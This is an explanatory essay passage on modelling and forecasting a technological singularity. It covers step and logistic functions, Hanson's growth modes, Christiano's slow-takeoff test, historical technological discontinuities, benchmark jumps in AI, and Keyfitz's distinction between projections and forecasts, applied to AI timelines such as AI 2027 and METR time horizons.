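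The economist Javier Birchenall, commenting in *Science* in 2026, warned against treating historical patterns as universal laws. The population case strongly supports him. The formula had a plausible mechanism, fit two millennia of data closely, and stayed within about 11% of the actual population for three decades after publication, yet none of this indicated that people would start having fewer children. Such a fit can still be useful over a short range. In 1960, the formula would have given a reasonable rough estimate for 1990.

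Because population can't become infinite, Johansen and Sornette interpreted a singularity in a fitted model as a sign that the system is approaching a change of regime, a point at which different forces take over. They placed the singularity at about 2050, but in their data the population's growth rate had already peaked around 1970, so they concluded that the transition had begun.

A change of regime did follow the 1960 paper, and the fall in birth rates since then is one of the largest changes in human history. But the date in the formula was a poor guide to its timing, since growth peaked more than sixty years before the supposed infinity and the transition has been spread over several generations. Johansen and Sornette's reading also seems hard to disprove, because it would have been confirmed whether the population stayed on the curve or left it.

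A weaker version of their claim holds. If growth follows a curve that becomes infinite at T, the curve must stop applying before T, so T is the latest date at which the pattern can end. In this case, biological limits made the latest possible date 2022, and the pattern had broken down by the mid-1970s. The equation contained no information about what would replace it. Smaller families ended the hyperbolic growth, but famine, war or a plague would have ended it too.

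## Whether the singularity can be modelled as a step function

The population formula describes the world up to a certain date but gives no usable values after it. A step function gives a definite value for every later date, so it is a natural way to model a permanent transition. However, it leaves out how the world got there and is suitable only for some purposes.

### A step as a very steep logistic curve

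The simplest step function is the Heaviside function, H(t), named after Oliver Heaviside, an English engineer who studied how electric circuits respond when switched on. H(t) is 0 when t is negative and 1 when t is positive, and its value at 0 is a matter of convention. Every other step is a stretched and shifted copy. The step in the earlier comparison of five curves, which jumped from 1 to 10 in year 9, is 1 + 9H(t − 9).

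Few quantities in the world change in literally no time, so a step usually stands in for something steep. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 shows how good the substitute is:

S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Before t0 the exponent is positive, so raising k makes the exponential larger and S smaller. After t0 the exponent is negative, so raising k brings S closer to 1. As k grows without limit, S approaches 0 at every time before t0 and 1 at every time after it, so its limit is the step function H(t − t0).

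For any finite k, the rise takes time. S reaches 10% when k(t − t0) equals −ln 9 and 90% when it equals ln 9, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.4/k.

Suppose the rise from 10% to 90% takes five years, so that k is about 0.88 per year, and the midpoint is in 2050. Readings taken once a century, in 2000 and 2100, would be 0 and 1 to within one part in a billion billion, so the change would look like a step. Monthly readings would show a gradual rise, with about 60 of them between 10% and 90% and none more than 1.9 percentage points above the last.

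A step is therefore an acceptable model when the transition is short compared with the interval of interest. For the five-year transition, the gap between the step and the curve averages 1.6% of the full rise when measured over a century, but about 15% over a decade. A steeper curve reduces the average gap but not the largest one, so the step describes the moment of change no better. Just before t0, the step is still at 0 and the curve is almost at 1/2, whatever k is.

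### Levels, growth rates, staircases and asymptotes

People who describe the singularity as a jump don't always say whether they mean a jump in the level of some quantity or in its growth rate. A step in level multiplies the quantity once, after which it grows at the same rate as before. If the growth rate steps instead, the quantity itself doesn't jump, but it rises at a different rate from then on.

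A lasting rise in the growth rate matters more in the long run than a one-time jump in output. If an economy growing at 2% a year triples its output overnight and then continues growing at 2%, its output after 20 years is about 4.5 times the starting level. If its growth rate instead rises to 20% a year, with no initial jump, its output after 20 years is about 38 times the starting level. In less than seven years, it overtakes the economy that tripled overnight.

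Many steps in a row make a staircase. AI capability, A, rises this way in Ord's model of AI research, so one can write it as a sum of steps:

A(t) = A0 + ΔA1 H(t − t1) + ΔA2 H(t − t2) + ...

Here ΔA1 is the gain from the first trip around the feedback loop, and t1 is the date that trip ends. A is constant between steps, but the process can still be self-reinforcing, because the size and date of each step can depend on A. Whether the flat intervals matter depends on how long the generation time is compared with the period of interest. Yearly steps look smooth on a chart covering a century, but they are abrupt for someone planning a month ahead.

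A vertical asymptote differs from a step, though the two can look alike on a graph, because the curve has no level at which to settle afterwards. The hyperbola 10/(10 − t), for example, passes every finite level before year 10. Bellina and colleagues make the same point about the smooth version of their model of innovation, which doesn't exist after the singularity date. A step is also infinitely steep for an instant, but it rises by a finite amount and then stays there, so modelling the singularity as a step means giving up the idea of infinite progress.

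### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models economic history as steps in growth rate. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them based on population figures, and found that three periods of exponential growth fitted them well.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Start of dominance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
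| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | About 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11% | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

This fit had an average error of 1.7%. A hyperbola fitted to the same data went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, though it had fewer adjustable parameters.

The date of 2020 looks odd for the Industrial Revolution. It comes from the way Hanson joined the modes. If x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one, he took total output to be

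(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists use this formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. With a = 1, it is a sum. With a very large a, total output is the larger of x and y, so growth switches to the new rate at once. With a small a, the two economies depend on each other and the switch is slow.

The formula contains the logistic curve. If x grows at rate g1 and y at rate g2, total output grows at the rate

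(g1 x^a + g2 y^a)/(x^a + y^a)

and this moves from g1 to g2 along a logistic curve with k = a(g2 − g1). Its midpoint is the date when x and y are equal. Hanson's values of a are 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. By the 4.4/k rule, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way to the farming rate. The change to the industrial rate takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234.

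Hanson described the change to farming as sharp and the change to industry as smooth, even though the change to farming took more than five times as many years. Both descriptions hold if one compares each change with the doubling time of the economy before it. The change to farming took about 1% of the hunters' doubling time, compared with nearly half of the farmers' doubling time for the change to industry. The change to farming looks like a step on a graph of two million years, though nobody living through it would have noticed a sudden change.

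Hanson's model hasn't done well since he published it. It implies growth of about 5.5% a year at the transition's midpoint in 2020, but the world economy grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s. Hanson tested the model by refitting it to data that ended in 1900. The doubling time of the industrial mode hardly changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4, but the transition moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates. This was an easier test than predicting a transition before it began, because the transition was already well under way in 1900.

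Hanson estimated that if a fourth growth mode brought a speed-up similar to the earlier ones, the economy would double every one to three weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. This caution is sensible because he had so few transitions to go on. His estimates of the date also depended heavily on what he assumed the modes had in common. If each mode multiplies world output by about the same amount, the next one was due in 1976 or 1996, both before he finished the paper. A different way of counting doublings gave 2067 or 2075.

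Sandberg pointed out that Hanson's model is unusual in placing several singularities in the past. A step in growth rate can happen more than once, unlike growth to infinity.

Ord's phases of an intelligence explosion have the same shape as one of Hanson's transitions, since the growth rate follows an S-curve from the speed of human research to the speed of machines. Someone who looked only at the exponential phases before and after the transition would see a step in the growth rate.

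### What a step captures and what it leaves out

A step function needs only three numbers: the level before the change, the level after it and the date. That is enough for many practical questions. A city deciding whether to build a railway that will last 60 years may care only about how people will travel before and after a change in technology, not during the two or three years in between. The step function also makes the change permanent, since under its formula the level never falls again. Of the five curves compared earlier, it is the only one that puts the whole change on a single date and has a settled level on each side.

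The step function is simple, but it leaves out the feedback. In the growth equation A' = f(A), the rate of change depends on A. If A stays at 1 for nine years, then f(1) must be 0, and A stays at 1 forever. No equation of this kind can produce the jump in year 9, so the modeller has to add it from outside the equation, at a set date.

A logistic curve has feedback, because it obeys S' = kS(1 − S), where k is the strength of the feedback. If the midpoint stays at the same date, stronger feedback requires a smaller starting value. Ten years before the midpoint, S is about 1 in 22,000 if k is 1 per year, and about 1 in 10^43 if k is 10 per year. As k approaches infinity, the starting value approaches zero and the curve becomes a step function, whose only parameter is the date of the change.

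The step function therefore represents irreversibility but not self-reinforcement, the definition's other condition. It represents even irreversibility incompletely, because it contains no causes that one could remove to test whether the change persists. If someone switches on a lamp and leaves it on, its brightness also follows a step function, even though the lamp is easy to switch off. With the hysteresis equation, by contrast, one can calculate how far the outside condition must fall before the jump reverses.

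A step also has no duration, and the duration may be what people most need to know. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines the speed of an AI takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his 2023 estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The essay compares such a takeoff to the slopes of Mount Everest, which rise continuously but are still too steep to ski down. Three years is negligible in Hanson's data, but a government would have to write new laws and retrain workers in that time, which is less than one term of office.

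A step function can be used to represent the singularity in a long history, or in a plan that depends only on the outcome, but not to explain why the transition happens or to work out whether anyone could slow it down.

### Why earlier data can't date a step

A step function is flat until it jumps, so data from before the jump show only that it hasn't happened yet. If x has been 1 every year until now, that record fits a jump next year exactly as well as a jump in 2200.

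A logistic curve allows some warning, but a steeper curve allows less. If people can measure S to within 1% of its final level, they can detect the five-year transition about 5.2 years before its midpoint, but a five-day transition only about 5.2 days before.

One can still put probabilities on the date. Suppose that as long as the step hasn't happened, it has a constant 5% chance per year of happening. The probability that it happens within t years is then

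1 − e^(−0.05t)

which is about 39% for ten years, 63% for twenty and 92% for fifty. (Counting in whole years gives 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, for ten.) If x jumps from 1 to 10, its expected value is

1 + 9(1 − e^(−0.05t))

The expected value of x follows a smooth curve, reaching 4.5 after ten years, 6.7 after twenty and 9.3 after fifty. It rises fastest at the start and then slows. The actual value of x is always either 1 or 10. The curve is smooth only because the date of the change is unknown, so it is no evidence that the change itself will be gradual.

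Many individual steps can add up to a smooth curve. A house gets electricity on a particular day, but the share of houses with electricity rises smoothly because electricians reach them on different days.

A period without a step gives some evidence about how likely a step is, though it can't reveal the date. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. The probability of ten years without a step is 60% in the first case and 90% in the second, so after such a decade the probability they give to the 5% figure should fall only modestly, from 50% to about 40%.

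### Christiano's test for gradual change

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test for distinguishing a gradual transition from an abrupt one after the fact. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the 

change is gradual, or a "slow takeoff", if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

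"Slow" is relative here. The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) passes the test even though it becomes infinite at year 10, because it doubles between years 2 and 6, before its first one-year doubling between years 8 and 9. The step from 1 to 10 fails because output is flat for nine years and then doubles instantly. The test therefore distinguishes an accelerating curve from a jump, however fast the curve eventually grows.

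The test also shows how quick a transition has to be to count as a jump. If output rises tenfold along a logistic curve and the middle 80% of the rise takes five years, output never doubles within a single year, so the transition does not count as a jump. The same rise would count as a jump if the middle 80% took two years.

AI Impacts applied the test to estimates of past world output, replacing one and four years with n and 4n years. It found two failures, both around the spread of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution passed the test. This matches Hanson's finding that farming arrived more abruptly than industry, but it isn't independent support, because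 AI Impacts and Hanson both relied largely on estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long.

The test may not measure progress in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI could improve steadily for years while its part was too small to affect the total. World output would then double abruptly without any abrupt change in the technology.

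A commenter on the same post replied with some arithmetic. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the total first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that doubling, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that is a four-year doubling, and the transition passes the test.

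The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI output was half of human output. Total output would have risen by only about 70% over the previous four years, even if human output grew 3% a year, so the transition would fail the test. On this simple model, the test mostly measures whether AI output grows more or less than about threefold a year.

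### Jumps in older technologies

If large jumps were common in the history of technology, a step function would be a reasonable default model. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record normally rises by one unit a year and then gains 50 units in ten years, the jump is worth 40 years, which is 50 years of progress minus the ten that passed.

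Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress, but many of those trends were so irregular that their next value was hard to predict. Only ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. About 32% of the trends contained one of these century-scale jumps. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treated this figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A Prior for Technological Discontinuities* describes a separate survey that found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8%.

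The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. A much weaker version was not available first because fission was newly discovered and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to sustain itself. The choice of measure still matters, since AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

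Some jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains the first non-stop transatlantic flight this way in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. Once their range was long enough, the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner, because it reflected 16 years of improvement in aeroplane speed all at once. Someone who had tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump.

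The size of a jump can also depend on the expected curve. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the growth of the largest British warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship size then stopped following the hyperbola, as population did a century later. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

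Some jumps also did not last. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month in 1858, after which messages went by ship again until 1866. Even while it worked, the cable was so slow that a ship could deliver any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly 4,000 years.

In other cases the jump began a period of faster growth. The highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year. After researchers found a new family of ceramic superconductors in 1986 and 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A step function for the temperature would miss most of that change, which was in the growth rate.

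AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump that put progress more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. One was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was error rates in an image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, persuading many researchers to adopt deep learning. The trend before AlexNet covered only two contests, so it was a weak basis for comparison.

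### Jumps in AI test scores

Researchers had a sharper dispute about jumps in AI in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which smaller language models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

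Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Many tasks gave credit only if every character of the answer was right. If a model gets each character right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-character answer right with probability p^10.

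| Chance of getting each character right | Average number of wrong characters | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The first two columns improve steadily. The last one stays near zero until p is about 80% and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition models just by choosing a stricter scoring method.

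This weakened the claim that larger models acquire new abilities without warning, but it didn't show that every jump is an illusion. A person who needs a correct bank transfer has no use for an account number with one wrong digit, so only the last column of the table matters to them. For that person, AI becomes useful over a narrow range of p, just as aeroplanes became useful for crossing the Atlantic only when they could fly far enough. The steadier columns are better for predicting when this will happen.

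Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a recent benchmark, have risen abruptly. It consists of small games without instructions, which people can solve and AI systems have to work out by playing. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. If scores were recorded only once a year, this rise would appear as a step.

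In monthly data, the change is a slope rather than a step. If the three scores lie on a logistic curve, its growth rate k is about 1.1 per month between the first two scores and 1.0 between the last two, so the rise from 10% to 90% would take a little over four months. The agreement between the two values is at best suggestive, because the scores come from only three systems from two companies.

The scoring also makes the rise steeper. ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of moves by the number a system makes, then squares the result. A system that solved every game with ten times as many moves as people would score 1%, and one that needed only a quarter more would score 64%. A system could therefore become several times more efficient while its score stayed close to zero. The score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software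 and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen much more steadily. Epoch AI calculates it by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assuming that scores rise along a logistic curve as capability overtakes difficulty. The index can therefore rise steadily even when scores on any one benchmark rise suddenly. The top score on the index went from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the recent rate, the top score rises only about 5 points in four months.

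In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year instead of about 8. If this change happened all at once, it was a step in the rate of progress. The four scores above imply average rates of roughly 9, 12 and 16 points a year, which could equally come from a gradual acceleration. In either case the rate about doubled, whereas each of Hanson's transitions multiplied the economic growth rate by more than a hundred.

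## The difference between a model and a forecast

If the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising at its recent rate of 16 points a year, it will go from 167 in September 2026 to 200 in the autumn of 2028. Demographers call a conditional statement like this a projection. It is correct whatever AI companies do next, because it follows from the starting score and the assumed rate. Without the condition, the claim that the score will reach 200 in the autumn of 2028 is what demographers call a forecast, and two more years of data could prove it wrong.

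### How demographers came to separate them

In 1972, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz gave a standard account of how a projection differs from a forecast. A projection works out the consequences of assumptions about births, deaths and migration, so it can be wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong. A forecast is an unconditional statement about the future population. Since nobody can know the future population exactly, a forecast should include probabilities.

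Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traced the distinction to an embarrassment in the 1940s. P. K. Whelpton, a pioneer in the field, had called his figures for future population "estimates". Then birth rates rose unexpectedly, and the official figures proved badly wrong. Statistical agencies couldn't stop publishing them, because demand was strong, but it would have been disastrous if the public had concluded that censuses were just as unreliable. Calling the figures "projections" protected the agencies from blame.

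Readers went on using the population projections as forecasts because they reasoned that an agency wouldn't choose assumptions it thought unreasonable. Keyfitz considered this arrangement a useful fiction for both sides. The US Census Bureau still maintained it in 1982, in a report that assumed net immigration would stay at 450,000 a year and never mentioned using the results as forecasts. By then the United Nations had largely dropped the fiction and described its middle figures as the trends that seemed "more likely to occur".

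Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, treated published projections as forecasts because people used them that way. He also doubted that they were really conditional, because the published assumptions were too vague or incomplete for anyone to calculate the published numbers from them. High and low variants added little to the middle figure unless readers knew whether the chance of an outcome between them was 50% or 99.9%.

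Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but he didn't say how likely it was to arrive outside those years. If he meant a one in twenty chance, its absence in 2031 would count heavily against his forecast, but if he meant one in three, it would count very little.

The 1960 population paper by von Foerster and colleagues made both kinds of statement, with an exact date in its title and a condition in its subtitle. According to Umpleby's list of papers, the three researchers published another paper in *Science* in April 1962, titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Taken as a projection, their 1960 claim was never refuted, because the population stopped growing as it had before and the condition failed. For the same reason, the claim gave no grounds to expect anything in particular in 2026.

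People still confuse models with forecasts. A letter in Physics Today urged people who report on climate change and Covid-19 to choose carefully between "forecast", "prediction" and "projection". Gilman complained in *The Future Has No Data* that people treat population figures for 2100 as the same kind of forecast as one for next week's weather.

### When a good explanation predicts badly

A model that includes the right causes may still forecast poorly. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli distinguished explaining, which means testing whether a cause has the effect a theory claims, from predicting, which means getting new observations right. Shmueli pointed out that a model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than one that includes it, although researchers often assume that a model good at one task must be good at the other.

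Suppose a fertiliser raises yields by 1%. A farmer tries it on four fields, where yields also change by about 10% from year to year for other reasons. The average change on four fields will typically miss the true effect by 10/√4, or 5 percentage points. A neighbour who wrongly believes that the fertiliser does nothing will miss it by only 1 point. The farmer is right that the fertiliser works, but the neighbour will usually make better predictions. The farmer would need more than about 100 fields to bring the typical error below 1 point and do better than the neighbour.

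In demography, the theory of the demographic transition holds that death rates fall as a country modernises and birth rates follow some time later. Keyfitz thought this seemed correct as an explanation of the past, but forecasters couldn't easily apply it because nobody knew how long the delay would be. Mexico's birth rate, for example, had stayed high well after its income, education and urbanisation gave reason to expect a fall. Adding causes to the theory often didn't solve the problem. If literacy and lower infant mortality reduce births, a forecaster has to predict literacy and infant mortality, which is also difficult.

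Forecasters of birth rates did well for decades with almost no theory. Birth rates in many of today's rich countries fell from about 1870 to 1935, and anyone who assumed that last year's decline would happen again was usually right. That rule left out what caused the decline, so forecasters who relied on it had no warning of the baby boom that followed.

The growth equation A' = kA^r explains how feedback could accelerate AI research, but the dates it predicts depend on the exponent r, which nobody has measured well. METR's trend in time horizons contains no mechanism. It may still be the better guide to the next year or two, but it would be a poor guide to when the underlying mechanism changes.

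Demographers have an advantage that AI forecasters mostly lack, because many future parents are already alive and a census can count them. Keyfitz calculated that if couples in a fast-growing country suddenly had only enough children to replace themselves, its population could still grow by as much as 70% over the next half century, because so many people were young and had yet to start families. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the data centres under construction, which provide some information about computing power a year or two ahead, but not about what researchers will discover with it.

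### Models that are good only within limits

A model that reaches infinity must eventually fail, so it can't be a good forecast for all dates, though it may still be useful before it fails. Sandberg warned against taking models of the singularity too literally and thought their predictions might matter less than what they reveal about assumptions. For example, if a small change in one exponent turns steady growth into explosive growth, researchers know to measure that exponent.

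Ord set a more demanding standard. He argued that a hyperbola is worth using if it fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple curves do and also explains why growth is so fast. That part could be short in time and still cover an enormous range of capability.

Suppose AI capability follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) for nine years, by which time it is growing at 100% a year, compounded continuously. The feedback loop then can't get any shorter, so growth stays at 100%, and capability goes from 10 in year 9 to about 27 in year 10. The hyperbola matches capability exactly for the first nine years but predicts that it becomes infinite in year 10. For planning during those nine years, the hyperbola is still a better model than an exponential based on the initial growth rate of 10%, which gives only 2.5 in year 9, when the true value is 10.

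This defence can excuse any failure, because whenever the data depart from the curve, the model's supporters can reply that the process has reached the end of the model's range. Sandberg also noted that people who believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try to fit models that contain one, so a collection of such models may partly reflect their builders' beliefs.

The defence is reasonable only if its supporters say in advance where the range ends, preferably in terms of something measurable. They might say, for instance, that the hyperbola should hold until companies can no longer shorten the time they take to train a new model. Several results would then count against it:

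- An equally simple curve predicts new data better within the stated range.
- The growth rate stops rising, even if the level is still close to the curve. The population formula failed this test more than twenty years before its totals looked wrong.
- The proposed mechanism is missing, for example because training times have stopped falling while growth continues to accelerate.
- Supporters have to move the end of the range after each failure.

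A good fit supports a model only where rival models would have fitted badly. In the earlier comparison of curves, a hyperbola and an exponential were hard to tell apart for the first five years, so a good fit over that period is weak evidence for either. Ord's proposal that leading AI companies might have to report their generation times would let outsiders check the mechanism without waiting for the curves to separate.

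### Turning a model into a forecast

A forecaster can start from a model, but has to add judgements that the model doesn't contain. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether METR will credit any AI system released by the end of 2028 with a 50% time horizon of at least 2,000 hours, a working year. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, horizons would have to double about 8.6 times, or at least once every 132 days.

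The earlier estimates of the doubling time were 89 days, about four months and 196 days. The horizon passes 2,000 hours in time at the two faster rates but not at the slowest. A forecaster might give the three rates weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. The probability of passing 2,000 hours in time is then the sum of the first two weights, 75%. These weights, like the other judgements in this example, are only illustrative.

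The doubling times are uncertain. If their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly a quarter in either direction, the chance of success is about 94% at the fast rate, 63% at the middle rate and 6% at the slow one. The weighted average is 61%. Most of the fall comes from the middle rate, because at four months per doubling the horizon reaches a working year less than four months before the deadline.

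A long pause, a chip shortage or a limit on what the method can achieve could also slow progress below all three trends. If the forecaster gives this a 20% chance and thinks a working year would then have only a 10% chance of arriving in time, the probability falls to 51%.

Finally, someone has to be able to determine whether the forecast came true. METR's tasks now take people 16 hours at most, and a test with year-long tasks would be slow and expensive to build. If there is a 30% chance that METR won't be able to measure a year-long horizon, and the rules count a missing measurement as a "no", the probability of a "yes" is only 36%.

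| Judgement added | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Weights on three trends | 75% |
| Uncertainty about each doubling time | 61% |
| Chance that all the trends fail | 51% |
| Chance that METR can't measure the result | 36% |

The final reduction has nothing to do with how capable AI will be. A better question would avoid it, perhaps by asking about tasks that companies already assign and pay for. Most public statements about the singularity are much harder to resolve. In 2026, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and LeCun disagreed. Both had the same information about what AI could do, but they had no agreed test to settle the matter.

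### Scoring a forecast

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring probabilities in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the usual version is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 36% to the METR question would score 0.36², or 0.13, if the answer was "no", and (0.36 − 1)², or 0.41, if it was "yes". Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

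Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 36% and says so, the expected score is 0.36 × 0.41 + 0.64 × 0.13, or about 0.23. Saying 10% to sound more decisive raises the expected score to about 0.30.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalizes overconfidence even in forecasters who are usually right. Suppose seven of ten predicted events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 90% chance averages 0.25, the same as someone who answered 50% every time. A forecaster who gave each event a 70% chance averages 0.21.

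A single score is very weak evidence about a forecaster, since a 36% event should happen more than a third of the time. Even ten questions about AI may provide less evidence than ten independent questions would, because their answers are correlated. If progress is faster than expected, a cautious forecaster may miss all ten for the same reason.

Keyfitz remarked that nobody could sensibly grade demographers by their accuracy, because a typical population forecast takes 20 or 30 years to check. By then it would be too late to encourage the demographer or warn them to stop. Economists who forecast unemployment learn within months whether they were right and can correct their methods. Keyfitz thought the longer delay made long-range forecasters less responsible.

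Kurzweil's date of 2045 has the same drawback. Forecasters can derive questions about the next year or two from such a date, but a good record on those is only partial evidence about later years. The population formula, for example, was still accurate in 1990 but failed later.

### AI timelines as scenarios, projections and forecasts

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known recent account of a coming intelligence explosion. It is a scenario, a detailed story about one way events could go, rather than a projection or a forecast in Keyfitz's sense. *Anticipating the Future* (Brown and Luttinen, 2025), a guide to terminology, lists scenarios as a separate category alongside projections, forecasts and predictions. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speeds up research on its own successors.

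Such a story is unlikely to come true in every detail. If it had 20 independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance of all 20 happening would be only 12%. The AI Futures Project said that when it wrote the scenario, 2027 was its single most likely year for the transition, but its members' median dates, by which they gave the transition a 50% chance of happening, were later. Many readers still took the title for a forecast, as Keyfitz would have predicted.

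A fairer check compares the speed of actual progress with the speed in the scenario. An early grading put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later one at "more like 75%". The simplest assumption is that all of the scenario's intervals stretch in the same proportion. The 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer then become about 35 months at 65% and 31 at 75%, which moves the milestone from March 2027 to March 2028 or late 2027.

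The assumption is convenient but doubtful. In a self-reinforcing process, a delay in getting useful AI researchers also delays the progress they would have brought, so later intervals could stretch more than earlier ones. The grades cover only the period before AI takes over research, so they are decent evidence about the trends the scenario started from but much weaker evidence about whether the feedback loop will be as strong as in the scenario. The scenario also gives no probabilities for its events, so no one can calculate a Brier score for it. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario could still be closer to the truth than a prediction of a third of that pace.

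The dates that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are projections rather than forecasts. That assumption has already proved fragile, since both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted or postponed training in 2026. The projections still set an upper limit on the probability that a forecast can give for each date. If AI has a 50% chance of reaching some level by a given date without delays, the chance can't be above 50% once delays are possible, provided the rest of the model is right. If delays had a 40% chance of occurring and would rule out arrival by that date, the forecast would be 30%.

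That calculation accounts for error in only one direction. Deliberate delays can make the model's dates too early, but the model may also underestimate what is technically feasible, making them too late, so the errors could partly cancel. A forecaster has to consider both, whereas someone making a projection can leave them to the reader.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed experts for their forecasts. The median expert had expected a score of 14% on one AI benchmark in 2026, but the actual score was 33%. How far behind in time this 19-point error put the experts depends on how fast scores on the benchmark were rising. If scores follow a logistic curve, going from 14% to 33% takes about a quarter as long as going from 10% to 90%. On a test like ARC-AGI-3, where the rise from 10% to 90% would take a little over four months, the experts would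 have been about five weeks behind. If that rise took four years, they would have been a year behind.

A median also doesn't show how confident the experts were. Two experts could both give 14% as their middle estimate, one with a range of 5% to 40% and the other with a range of 10% to 18%, but only the first would have allowed for a score of 33%. Keyfitz's objection to high and low variants applies here too. The miss is a reason to suspect that experts expect too little of AI, but establishing a general bias would require many such questions, with probabilities, on benchmarks that weren't chosen for their surprising results.

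### Whether anyone could forecast a prediction horizon

In Sandberg's "prediction horizon" sense, the singularity is the point beyond which nobody can predict events. It may still be possible to forecast when that point will arrive, just as a person can be confident that a lottery draw will take place next Tuesday and that its result will be unpredictable.

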